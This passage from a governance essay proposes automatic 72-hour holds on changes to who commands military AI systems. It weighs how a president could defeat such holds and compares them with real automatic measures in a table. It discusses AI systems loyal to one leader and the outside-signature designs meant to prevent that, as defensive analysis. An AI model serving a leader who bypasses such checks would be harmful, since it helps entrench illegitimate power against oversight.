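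If the president was telling the truth, the automatic sanction has changed the country's commander during an attack. Hackers able to alter the log could have caused the suspension themselves. The hold could also be dangerous because it leaves the compromised chain of command in place for up to three days, so the judges would need the power to lift it on Saturday morning if the evidence was good. If the president was lying, the hold gives the legislators two days to call witnesses while the usual officers still control nearly every system.

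The president could send guards to close the legislature and wait for the 72 hours to run out. The hold should therefore continue until the legislature votes, and end if members meet and do not uphold it. A low quorum and remote voting would keep the president's opponents from prolonging the hold by staying away.

### Where the hold fails

All this works only if the contractors obey the auditor, and the president could threaten them with prosecution or send soldiers to their offices. Carrying out a hold is less risky than carrying out a suspension, since an engineer only has to leave a list unchanged for three days under a published law, while a general has to decide which of two presidents to follow. But an engineer employed by the president's office may still make the change, and it will take effect unless the systems are designed to require outside signatures, as with the split key described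 earlier for AI chips.

A hold also can't stop a change of loyalty that is hidden or already complete. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a head of state whose AI systems already obey him personally by the time he cancels an election. A hold triggered by the cancellation would work only if the systems ignored the only person they obey. Freezing the situation at that point would protect the entrencher, whose control is already in place.

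Some harm comes from inaction. If a president postpones an election, a hold on the decree is useless unless officials also print ballots and open polling stations. The law would have to define the status quo as holding the election on schedule and give local officials the money to run it.

Finally, a hold gives an independent legislature time, but it is no help if the reviewers support the leader, as El Salvador's Assembly did.

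### What may safely run without a decision

The cases suggest four conditions for a measure that takes effect automatically.

An automatic hold should be reversible. One test is what harm would remain if officials lifted it the next day. Suspending a contract may only delay the work, but banning a candidate's broadcasts in the last days before a vote may change who wins. Compensation can repair some of the remaining harm. Ackerman wanted the state to compensate innocent people fully for being detained in an emergency, and a legislature could do the same for companies harmed by a mistaken hold. In the earlier model of false alarms, a hold was also much easier to justify than a full response because it was reversible.

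An automatic hold should last only as long as the reviewers need. Repeat holds also need a limit, or opponents could keep a government under one three-day hold after another.

An automatic hold should apply to a kind of act, whoever holds the office, and never to named people or parties. Canada's order to freeze accounts described a kind of conduct, but it reached most of the people affected through a list of names from the police. The sanctions on Iran target one state, which made it easier for Russia and China to treat the complaint as a political move by Iran's opponents.

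Several bodies should also each be able to carry out an automatic hold, so that capturing one does not block it. But involving more bodies means more mistakes, which a country can tolerate only if the hold is mild.

| Measure | Reversible | Brief | General | Several executors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on a protested US contract | Yes | Up to 100 days | Yes | No, the agency itself |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Only by a vote without a veto | No end date | No | Yes, but some refuse |
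| Canada's frozen accounts | Mostly | About a week | Only on paper | Many banks, one police list |
| Suspension of a president | Hardly | Until a court rules | Yes | No |
| 72-hour hold on command lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if designers build it in |

The last entry has to be settled before the armed forces start using the systems. After that, adding outside signatures would itself change who controls the military's AI, and would need the president's agreement.
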